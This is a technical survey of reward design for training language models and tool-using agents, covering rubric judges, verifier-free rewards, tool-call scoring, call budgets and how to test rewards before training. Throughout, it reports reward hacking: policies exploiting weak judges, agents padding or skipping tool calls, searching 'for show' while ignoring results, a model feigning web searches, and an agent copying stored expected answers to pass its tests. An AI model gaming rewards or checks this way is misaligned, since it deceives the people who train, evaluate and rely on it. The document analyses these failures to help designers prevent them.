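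A weighted sum also lets minor merits make up for a serious error. Suppose the rubric for the packing request has one essential criterion (gives the temperature that the tool returned), two important ones (recommends specific clothes, mentions rain) and one optional one (gives the time of the forecast). The weights add up to 2.7. An answer that meets only the temperature and clothes criteria earns 1.7/2.7 = 0.63, and so does an answer that invents the temperature but meets the other three criteria.

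### Exploiting the judge and exploiting the rubric

A policy can score well on a rubric without giving better answers, either because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet or because the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7B model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, checked the results.

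To find judge errors, they looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they collected the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w_k$ is its weight. With the weak judge, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. These figures are probably underestimates because the panel had to be unanimous.

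Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response was about the right topic but did not make the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Splitting a criterion such as "names the hotel and its price" into two would therefore help with either judge.

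Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubric. After medical training with that judge, the panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

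The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria requiring some content to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria requiring correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria it met fell slightly. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims. This is consistent with the weights causing the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to test it.

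These results seem to conflict with the finding that cheap judges are good enough. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, while Gemma 4 26B, one of the best judges for training in Plesner and colleagues' study, agreed with theirs on about 79%. Training length may explain some of the difference. Plesner and colleagues' HealthBench runs used about 12,000 prompts, counting repeats, while Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about 63,000. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so a shorter run would have ended before the decline.

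The studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues scored the trained policies with rubrics, so their results can't show whether answers got worse in ways the rubrics ignored. On their legal and financial tasks, average response length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. The extra length resembles the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found, though some of it may have been useful detail.

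Checking for judge errors with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy. They sample responses with the rubric in the prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to produce them with and without the rubric. The calculation is the same as for hint reliance, described earlier, but divided by length. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric unaided. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward could not be used to tell when to stop in any run. The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it only measures whether the policy has absorbed the rubric's content.

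### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge only for criteria that a program can't check. When a criterion concerns a specific value, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the stored one. The extracting model doesn't see the stored value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response.

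They also set the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. In the packing example, the answer with the invented temperature would then get 0 instead of 0.63, and the other answer would still get 0.63. However, a rubric with many essential criteria could make nonzero rewards rare, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images. Across 15 benchmarks, it scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a reward based on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. A program or judge can check the answers in most of these benchmarks, so the gain is unlikely to come from longer responses. For tool use, the value to compare could come from the tool's reply, so the designer would not have to store a value that changes every day, such as a temperature.

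### Rubric scores for tool-using agents

Tool-using agents usually have some check of the outcome, so a rubric can supplement it instead of replacing it. The Agents-A1 team used a rubric only to rank failed rollouts. The outcome reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, and a judge also measures the share of rubric criteria that each rollout meets. The advantage is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,\mathbb{1}[r_i^{\text{out}} = 0]\,A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

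where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares outcomes across the whole group and $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ compares rubric scores among the failures only. Successful rollouts get no rubric bonus because they should already meet every criterion.

Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds and the other three meet 75%, 50% and 25% of the criteria. The outcome reward alone gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With the rubric, the failures get +0.04, −0.58 and −1.19. If all the rollouts fail, the rubric scores still provide a signal, while the outcome reward gives none. But the best failure can get a positive advantage, so if the judge overrates failed attempts, training can still make the model more likely to repeat them.

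The team trained on 64 hard tasks, chosen because the agent often came close to solving them. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model's average on τ²-Bench rose from 32.5% to 82.5%. That gain is hard to interpret because the team measured the starting model at 32.5%, while the official figure was 81.2%. On VitaBench, a benchmark of services such as food delivery, the score rose from 26.0% to 44.2%. The team did not report a run without the rubric score, so the rubric's contribution to these gains is unknown.

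ParaAgent, which searches a large tool library, has the opposite rule. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges the final answer, and its score has a weight of 1.0. The share of reference tools that the agent calls has a weight of 0.4, and the share that it finds has a weight of 0.1. A separate reward scores how well the plan is ordered, but Yue and colleagues multiply it by the answer score, so a failed rollout gets no reward for its plan. Without this multiplication, success on ToolBench fell from 49.7% to 40.6%.

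The two rules differ because the scores measure different things. The Agents-A1 rubric measures how much of the task the agent completed, which is useful to know when it fails. ParaAgent's plan score measures whether the agent's own plan is grounded in the tools it found and orders them correctly. A plan can meet that standard but leave out a tool the task needs. A designer should give failed rollouts extra credit only for progress that would still count if the agent went on to succeed.

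In either design, the judge's input should include the tools' replies as well as the final answer. Without the replies, the judge can't check whether an agent that reports light rain in Paris got this from the forecast or made it up.

### VeriFree: the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, remove the verifier. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, then the reference answer is inserted after it. The reward is the probability that the policy would have given that answer.

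Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the policy's answer and $y^*$ the reference answer. Under an exact-match reward, the expected reward is the average over reasoning and answers of an indicator that is 1 when $y = y^*$. For a fixed piece of reasoning, only one term in the sum over possible answers is not zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid z}\big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big]$$

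So if $y^*$ is the only correct answer, rewarding its probability has the same expected value as sampling an answer and checking it. The gradient is also the same on average:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer, as SFT would, but with little weight when the reasoning leads to a different answer. Suppose the reasoning concludes that seven apples are left and the reference answer is six. Two earlier methods would still give full weight to training the model to answer "six", which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning.

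VeriFree gives a less noisy estimate because it removes the luck of which answer the policy happens to sample. If $G$ is the gradient estimate from one sampled answer, its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid z)\big]$$

The VeriFree estimate is exactly $\mathbb{E}[G \mid z]$, so it keeps the first part and drops the second, which can't be negative. For example, suppose one piece of reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. With one sampled answer for each, the better reasoning gets a higher reward than the other in 48% of cases, the same reward in 44% and a lower reward in 8%. VeriFree always gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.2.

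### Why VeriFree still favours the reference's wording

The derivation assumes that only one string is correct. If the reference is "8/5", an answer of "1.6" is also right, but its probability doesn't count towards the reward. The table shows how this can favour worse reasoning. It compares the probability of each answer after two different pieces of reasoning, assuming an ideal judge.

| | "18 °C" | "18 degrees Celsius" | Wrong answer | Expected reward from the judge | VeriFree reward |
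|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first leads to a correct answer more often, but VeriFree rewards the second more because it leads to the reference's wording more often. The update then makes that wording even more likely. This may be harmless for a short answer with a standard form. For longer answers, the probability becomes tiny. A 40-token answer has a probability of only 1.5% if the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9.

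Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree needed only one reference answer in practice, even where other forms of the answer were valid. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it improved a 1.7B model from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a judge model provided the rewards. MMLU-Pro suits the method because each question has one correct option. VeriFree also needs no memory for a judge model.

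The experiments did not involve tools. In principle, the reasoning $z$ could include tool calls and their replies. The Paris rollout that used `forecast` would earn a high reward because "18 °C" is a likely answer after that tool's reply. The designer would have to check separately that the agent gives the answer, because training replaces the agent's own answer with the reference.

### References built from the model's own attempts

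All the reference-based methods so far need someone to supply the reference. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) instead builds one from the policy's own attempts. A frozen copy of the starting model reads a group of attempts at the same task and combines them into a single reference answer. If the answer is a number, a program compares each attempt with it. For open-ended tasks, the model derives a rubric from the reference answer, and a judge scores the attempts against the rubric.

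Different attempts may each get some parts right, so the combined answer can be better than any of them. It can also disagree with the majority, unlike a reference chosen by voting. But it comes from the same model, so it tends to repeat mistakes the model makes consistently.

Suppose a model reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius in six of eight attempts and converts it correctly in the other two. If the combined answer matches the six wrong attempts, each of them gets an advantage of +0.58 and each correct attempt gets −1.73. The update makes the error more common, so the next group agrees more strongly and the reward rises. Zhu and Kang found the same problem when they trained a model on its own wrong answers.

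Agreement is better evidence when the attempts don't share a source of error. Two attempts that get 18 °C from different weather services are better evidence for that answer than eight that agree because they misread the same reply. A designer could therefore build reference answers only from attempts that used different tools, and have a person check a sample of the cases where they all agree.

### Which method suits which task

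A program should normalise and compare short answers that have a standard form, such as numbers or dates, and a judge should review the answers it rejects. For short answers with many possible wordings, a judge given the reference answer is the best-supported option. VeriFree is worth trying when running a judge is not feasible and the answer is short enough to have one usual form.

Long answers need a rubric, preferably one written from a reference answer. The rubric should include criteria for content, accuracy and relevance, and a program should check any value that appears in a tool's reply. If the agent also has to change something, the rubric should supplement a check of the final state. References built from the model's own attempts make most sense when there is nothing else to compare with and a person can still check some of them.

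Before training with any judge, the designer should have people label a few hundred of the policy's own outputs, then count the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, and with a weak policy it is important that the judge rarely accepts wrong answers. The designer should repeat the check during training on outputs that have only recently started to earn reward, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that errors grew among these outputs. For a rubric, it also helps to have people or a strong model compare new and old answers without seeing the criteria.

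## How agents exploit the scoring formula

An agent can earn undeserved reward even when the reference answers are right and no judge makes a mistake. If the formula gives credit for making many tool calls, or for making none, training pushes the agent to do so whether or not it helps the user. These exploits don't require access to the answers. They often show up in simple counts, such as the number of calls per question.

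### Too many calls when only recall counts

Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent makes. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a reference call. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+g}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, $m$ is the number of matches, $c$ is the number of calls the agent makes and $g$ is the number of reference calls. The table shows four agents on a task with three reference calls.

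| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the three reference calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes those three and 15 others | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Makes one reference call and stops | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Makes two reference calls and one wrong call | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on chemistry questions that need two to six calls, such as finding a compound's database number and then using it to look up the molecular weight. They based the reward only on recall, the share of reference calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. An episode ended when the model wrote an answer or used up its 16 turns.

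After 100 training steps, the model averaged 18.33 tool calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the references. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of episodes ended without an answer. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision was 19.70%, which gave a tool F1 of 32.82%. The untrained model's tool F1 was 85.62%.

Agents behave this way because, under the formula, an extra call can add a match and never lowers the reward, while writing the answer adds no reward and ends the episode. The second agent in the table would get a higher reward than the fourth, so GRPO would reinforce its 15 useless calls along with its three good ones.

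Replacing recall with F1 fixed the problem. Dariani and colleagues tested three versions, and with each, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always gave an answer. The highest tool F1 was 95.38%. The version they adopted scored 92.11% but did better on arguments, which it also checks. It counts a repeated call as extra. Another version compared only sets of tool names, so it couldn't penalise repetition. Only 0.6% of the calls made by the model trained with it repeated a tool, which shows that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a gap in the formula within 100 steps.

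F1 can also penalise useful behaviour. In one rollout, the model mistyped an argument's name, read the error message and corrected the call. With three reference calls, the failed attempt lowers F1 from 1 to 0.86. Retrying is still worthwhile, because the two later calls needed the result, but an agent that tests an unfamiliar tool before relying on it loses reward each time.

A good F1 score also doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Dariani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Llama model after SFT, its tool F1 rose from 94.75% to 95.93%, but a judge accepted only 64.0% of its answers, down from 69.5%. One of their F1 versions also checked that the tools' results appeared verbatim in the answer. Only 57% of numerical results matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The check therefore rejected many good answers, and training was less stable than with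 the other two versions. A numerical tolerance would have avoided most of those rejections.

Some partial-credit rewards have a milder form of the same gap. According to Liu and colleagues, calls that match nothing in the reference earn no credit under the MATCH reward but aren't penalised. ToolRL's formula as published compares sets of tool names, so an agent that requested the weather in Paris and 20 other cities would still get full marks for the Paris request. Training on single steps, as ToolRL does, limits the damage because the model can't keep calling tools over many turns.

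### Too few calls when only precision counts

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, found the same problem with recall and the opposite one with precision. They trained agents on tasks made up of sub-questions with known answers. If a task has $n$ sub-questions and the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ calls, then

$$r = \frac{\hat n}{n}, \qquad p = \frac{\hat n}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

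This reward counts solved sub-questions instead of matched calls, so the agent can choose its own route to each answer.

When Tian and colleagues rewarded only recall, the number of turns per task grew rapidly until training collapsed. When they rewarded only precision, the number of turns fell sharply, and training collapsed later. Training with F1 remained stable.

Suppose a task has four sub-questions. An agent that makes one call and solves one sub-question has a precision of 1, while an agent that makes five calls and solves all four has a precision of 0.8. A precision reward therefore favours the agent that stopped early. F1 favours the second agent, scoring it 0.89 and the first 0.40.

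The precision term's effect also depends on which tools the training tasks offer. When only the necessary tools were available, the model never had to reject a plausible but wrong one, and it performed worst. Adding random irrelevant tools improved performance, and adding a mix of similar and dissimilar ones improved it more.

In ASTRA's synthetic environments, one call is enough to answer a sub-question. Real software often requires a search followed by a second call to open the result. An agent that needs two calls for every sub-question can't get a precision above 0.5, even if it makes no unnecessary calls. For such tools, the designer should count the calls a competent solution needs instead of the sub-questions.

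### S1-VL's full marks for using no tool

A penalty for too many calls can remove tool use altogether. *S1-VL* (2026), from the ScienceOne AI team, describes how this happened to a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions about images. The model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image before it answers. The original reward was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

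where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{con}}$ measures whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether the last crop shows the relevant part of the image. The tool score $r_{\text{tool}}$ was 1 for zero calls or one call, then declined with each further call.

The model stopped using the tool because, early in training, answering directly was the easier way to a high reward. A direct answer received the full tool-use score and avoided the check on the crop, which a model often fails at that stage.

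The team made two changes. Zero calls now gave a tool score of 0, and any rollout with at least one call got a bonus:

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The table compares the formulas when the answer is correct and the reasoning is sound. It assumes that a rollout without a crop is judged on its reasoning alone.

| Rollout with a correct answer | Original reward | Revised reward |
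|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Eight useful crops | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The revised reward stopped the collapse. With this stage of training, accuracy on detailed questions about high-resolution images rose from 86.4% to 91.4%. But the revised formula allows a new exploit, shown in the third row. A model that already knows the answer earns more by making a pointless crop than by answering directly, even though the crop fails its check.

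A wrong answer may also earn a reward. According to the description of the method, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the printed formula omits this rule. Without it, one idle call would earn 0.2 however bad the answer was. A designer who copies the formula should add the rule.

### What bonuses for tool use can teach

OpenAI found that a training bug had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour at deployment. Counting the browser calls would not have revealed the problem, because there were plenty of them, so a designer also has to read what the calls contain.

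A bonus for calling the right tools may not improve an agent's results. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studied agents that can operate software either by clicking on the screen or by calling tools. A bonus for tool calls, given whether or not the agent succeeded, raised the use of spreadsheet tools from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps. The agents learned to choose the tools but not to use them well, and none of the 48 held-out tasks went from consistent failure to consistent success.

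Designers can avoid rewarding unnecessary calls by making the tool score depend on whether the task needs a tool. *ARCHER* (2026) does this for small models with a calculator. If the reference solution uses the calculator, the model gets 0.2 for calling it, 0.2 for getting results back and 0.6 for staying consistent with the correct calculations. If the reference doesn't use it, the model gets 1 for making no call and 0.8 for making any. This removes S1-VL's incentive to avoid the tool and most of the incentive to make unnecessary calls. However, a model that correctly works out 20 × 0.6 in its reasoning gets no tool credit if the reference used the calculator.

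*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) identifies unnecessary tool calls with a judge model instead of the reference. GPT-5 Nano uses the question, the type of tool and the input to judge whether a competent model could have answered without the call. The reward deducts points for unnecessary calls but adds none for necessary ones, since rewarding those could encourage extra calls. A call that checks a sum the agent has already worked out counts as unnecessary, so the penalty can discourage verification. Designers may want such checks when mistakes have serious consequences.

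### Giving tool credit only for correct answers

Gating means that a rollout gets credit for its tool use only if its answer is right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested this on a model that is itself a judge. It reads two long answers to a question, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

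where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the model picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing the right tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sign is 0 when $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 0, so a wrong choice earns nothing.

Without the tool term, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and became less accurate. With the term but no gate, it searched too much in both training and testing. With both, it neither avoided searching nor searched too much. Doubling the weight on tool use made no statistically significant difference, so the gate seems to matter more than the exact weight.

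The effect is clearest when every rollout in a group gives the wrong answer. If one of four rollouts searches, an ungated reward gives it an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces searching that didn't help. A gated reward gives all four an advantage of 0.

Gating tool credit on a correct answer gives a policy no guidance when it most needs it. Hu and colleagues' model chose between two answers, so guessing would earn the reward half the time, but on a task that a policy solves in 1% of attempts, gated tool credit is as rare as the outcome reward. Ungated credit for valid calls, like TIER's, can help there, but a policy may exploit it by calling tools that always run.

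Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, add a cap to the gate. They trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent for a search engine whose results depend heavily on wording, so the agent may need to rephrase a query many times. A judge gives the answer a grade $y$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the two main reward terms are

$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9y, \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

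where $N$ is the number of tool calls. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls, and it is too small to compensate for a worse answer. An answer with a grade of 0.75 earns at most 0.78, while a fully correct answer earns 0.90 without any calls.

However, GRPO-style normalisation can make even a small bonus matter. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are fully correct, half with 10 calls and half with 20. The shorter searches earn a reward of 0.945 and the longer ones 0.99, but after normalisation their advantages are −1 and +1. The update favours the longer searches as strongly as it would favour right answers over wrong ones in a group split evenly between the two. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the Amazon team did for its search agent, would keep the effect small.

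The trained agent averaged 54.9 calls per question in testing. The bonus can't fully explain this, because calls beyond the 30th earn nothing extra. Another version with the same bonus kept every search result in its context, instead of just the five most recent, and averaged 29.5 calls. Accuracy on XBench, a set of search questions, rose from 51.1% before training to 59.8%, but Nong and colleagues had no run without the bonus, so it is unknown how much the bonus contributed.

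The formula also subtracts 0.05 for each detected repetition, up to a total of 0.5. A further call adds at most 0.0045 to the reward, so exact repetition isn't worthwhile. A slightly reworded search may escape detection, but it may also be a sensible attempt to find something the first search missed.

### Call budgets with slack

A budget sets how many calls an agent can make before it loses reward. Abdelaziz and colleagues needed one because their reward included a form of recall, the share of reference steps completed in a valid order. Their penalty is

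$$R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5\cdot\frac{\max(0,\ c-B)}{B}, \qquad B = g + \lceil 0.5\,g \rceil$$

where $c$ is the number of calls the agent makes and $g$ is the number in the reference. Harder tasks get more spare calls.

The penalty for extra calls has a weight of 0.15, and completing the reference steps has a weight of 0.5. An agent that makes 12 calls on a four-call task with a budget of six loses 0.075. Completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125, so a long search still raises the score if it finds a missing step.

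Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the budget by retraining a 4-billion-parameter model without the penalty and again without the slack.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, penalising every extra call gave worse results than no penalty. On T-Eval, which scores separate tool-use skills such as planning and retrieval, the penalty gave slightly better results. The results are for one model, and several gaps are small enough that repeated runs could change them.

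Extra calls within the budget can still lower the reward, because another term, with a weight of 0.2, measures the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference. If an agent adds two lookups with other tools to a four-call task, it stays within the budget but its reward falls by 0.067. A designer who wants to allow exploratory lookups should exclude them from both this term and the budget term.

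The number of calls is an unreliable sign of waste. *RideWay* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of attempts by tool-using agents. When two attempts differed only in the number of tool calls, exactly half the votes went to the attempt with fewer calls. Some extra calls were avoidable, but others checked that a plan was feasible or still met the user's constraints.

A budget can also be set without a reference. The image-reasoning experiments in *Diversity Over Frequency* use a fixed limit and deduct points only for calls above it. This is simple, but the same limit can be too generous for an easy task and too strict for a hard one. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a method for training web agents, compares each rollout with the most efficient one in the batch and gives credit for efficiency only when the answer is right. The standard therefore adapts to what the policy has found, but a lucky guess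 after one search can make careful rollouts look wasteful.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can make a policy avoid tools before it has learned when they help. S1-VL's first reward had this effect. It is safer to start with a generous tool-call budget and tighten it only after the agent succeeds regularly and the logs contain calls that add nothing.

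### Testing a reward before training

A designer can find many of these problems without training a model, by writing a few artificial rollouts and scoring them. Suppose a user wants the temperature in Paris and London, and the reference has two `get_weather` calls. Five scripted agents attempt the task:

- The reference agent makes the two reference calls.
- The call-everything agent makes those two calls and 18 valid but irrelevant ones.
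- The call-nothing agent guesses, and its answer is wrong.
- The repeating agent makes each reference call five times.
- The alternative agent gets both temperatures from the `forecast` tool.

Every agent except the call-nothing agent gives the right answer. The table shows how four of the rewards above would score each agent. The LexiHorizon scores apply if the program detects all eight repeated calls.

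| Agent | Recall | F1 | Abdelaziz and colleagues | LexiHorizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Call everything | 1 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Call nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat | 1 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Each reward has a different weakness. Recall gives the reference agent and the two wasteful ones the same score. F1 separates them, but gives the valid alternative the same score as doing nothing. The budgeted reward scores the alternative below the agent that calls everything. LexiHorizon scores the alternative fairly but ranks the call-everything agent highest. That ranking may be acceptable for difficult searches but not for a weather request.

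The full test takes four steps:

1. Choose about 20 tasks of different lengths, including some that need no tool and some with a known alternative solution.
2. Write the five rollouts for each task. If the reward includes a bonus for tool use, add an agent that makes one pointless call and then answers correctly.
3. Score them with the same program that training will use. This also reveals undefined cases, such as the precision of an agent that makes no calls.
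4. Compute the GRPO advantages for realistic groups, such as one in which every answer is correct.

The reference and alternative agents should get about the same reward, and more than the others. On tasks that need no tool, the agent that answers correctly without a call should score highest. If the ranking is wrong, the designer can change the formula and rescore the same rollouts in seconds.

Scripted agents reveal only the exploits that the designer has thought of, so the designer should follow them with a short training run. The chemistry model's problem was obvious within 100 steps. The log should include the number of calls per task, the share of repeated calls, the share of rollouts with no calls and the share of rollouts that reach the turn limit. If any of these changes sharply while the reward rises, the designer should read some of the rollouts before continuing.

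## How agents reach the reference answer without doing the task

An agent can give the reference answer without doing the work the designer wanted to reinforce. It may run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory, or it may copy the answer from a file that someone left accessible. An outcome check gives these rollouts full reward, so GRPO makes them more likely. The number of calls can look normal, so the problem may not be visible in the logs used to detect over-calling.

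### Searching for show

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call one form of this problem tool-call hacking. A research agent makes well-formed searches and gives the right answer, but neither its reasoning nor its answer depends on the search results. The reward for such agents is usually a weighted sum of a format score and an answer score, neither of which measures whether the agent used the results. This problem is less likely with calculators because their output usually goes straight into the answer, whereas a search result affects the answer only through the agent's reasoning, and the agent can ignore it.

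The habit does little harm when the agent can answer correctly from memory. It matters when the agent can't, as with today's temperature in Paris, and makes up an answer after a search that looks diligent.

Ma and colleagues found two signs of this problem in DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained with format and answer rewards. When they retrained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which it needs to read the pages it finds. This is weak evidence, because the short extracts in search results may be enough for many questions. The second sign is more direct. When they replaced the content of a tool's reply with the single word "content", the agent often continued as if it had found the information, though they give only one example and don't report a rate.

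### A reward that ties the answer to the evidence

Proof-of-Use gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool reply, the agent must state whether the reply was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. The reward for a correctly formatted rollout is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{sens}} + \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}}{3}$$

and a badly formatted one gets −1. The four terms work as follows:

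- $R_{\text{cite}}$ averages +1 for every step with a valid citation and −1 for every step without one.
- $R_{\text{sens}}$ measures whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a reply helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. If the agent called it unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far the probability rises.
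- $R_{\text{support}}$ is a judge's rating of how well the cited passages support the answer.
- $R_{\text{correct}}$ is a judge's comparison of the answer with the reference.

The weight $\alpha$ falls as the policy's accuracy rises, so training moves from rewarding support to rewarding correctness.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. Replacing the passages lowers the probability of "helpful" from 0.9 to 0.2 if the agent reads them, but has no effect if the agent searches but ignores the results. The table assumes that the sensitivity term is 0 when the agent does not search.

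| Rollout | Citations | Sensitivity | Support | Correct | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence, right answer | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Searches for show, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Answers directly, right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Trusts an outdated page, wrong answer | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The reward favours the agent that uses its evidence, but it also scores a wrong answer with good citations at least twice as high as a right answer given directly. That may suit a research assistant whose users need sources, but it would teach a general assistant to search for things it already knows.

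Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, after SFT on trajectories from GPT-5. On seven question sets, it scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools. On HotpotQA, a judge accepted 67.2% of its answers, compared with 61.7% of DeepResearcher's. The model scored 45.5% after SFT alone, so imitation of GPT-5 doesn't explain the lead. Without the support term, training became unstable and often collapsed. Accuracy measures the problem only indirectly. A better test would count how often each agent's answer changes when the evidence changes.

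*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) similarly compares how likely the agent's next action is with and without the retrieved evidence, and penalises steps that would have been the same without it. The method needs no human labels or extra rollouts.

### Stored answers within reach

An agent with access to files may find the reference answer in them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a company's contract-review system, in which one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the agent's test score. The agent's workspace still contained results from earlier runs, including the expected answers. The agent found these and copied the answer for the current case word for word. It passed all 47 cases, but in a sandbox without those files it passed only 68.1%.

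Across six sets of tests, agents that could read stored answers always scored 100%, while agents in a clean sandbox scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean sandbox also removed the agents' tools, which may explain some of the difference. Wahi's system changed prompts rather than model weights, but reinforcement learning would have given the copied answers full reward.

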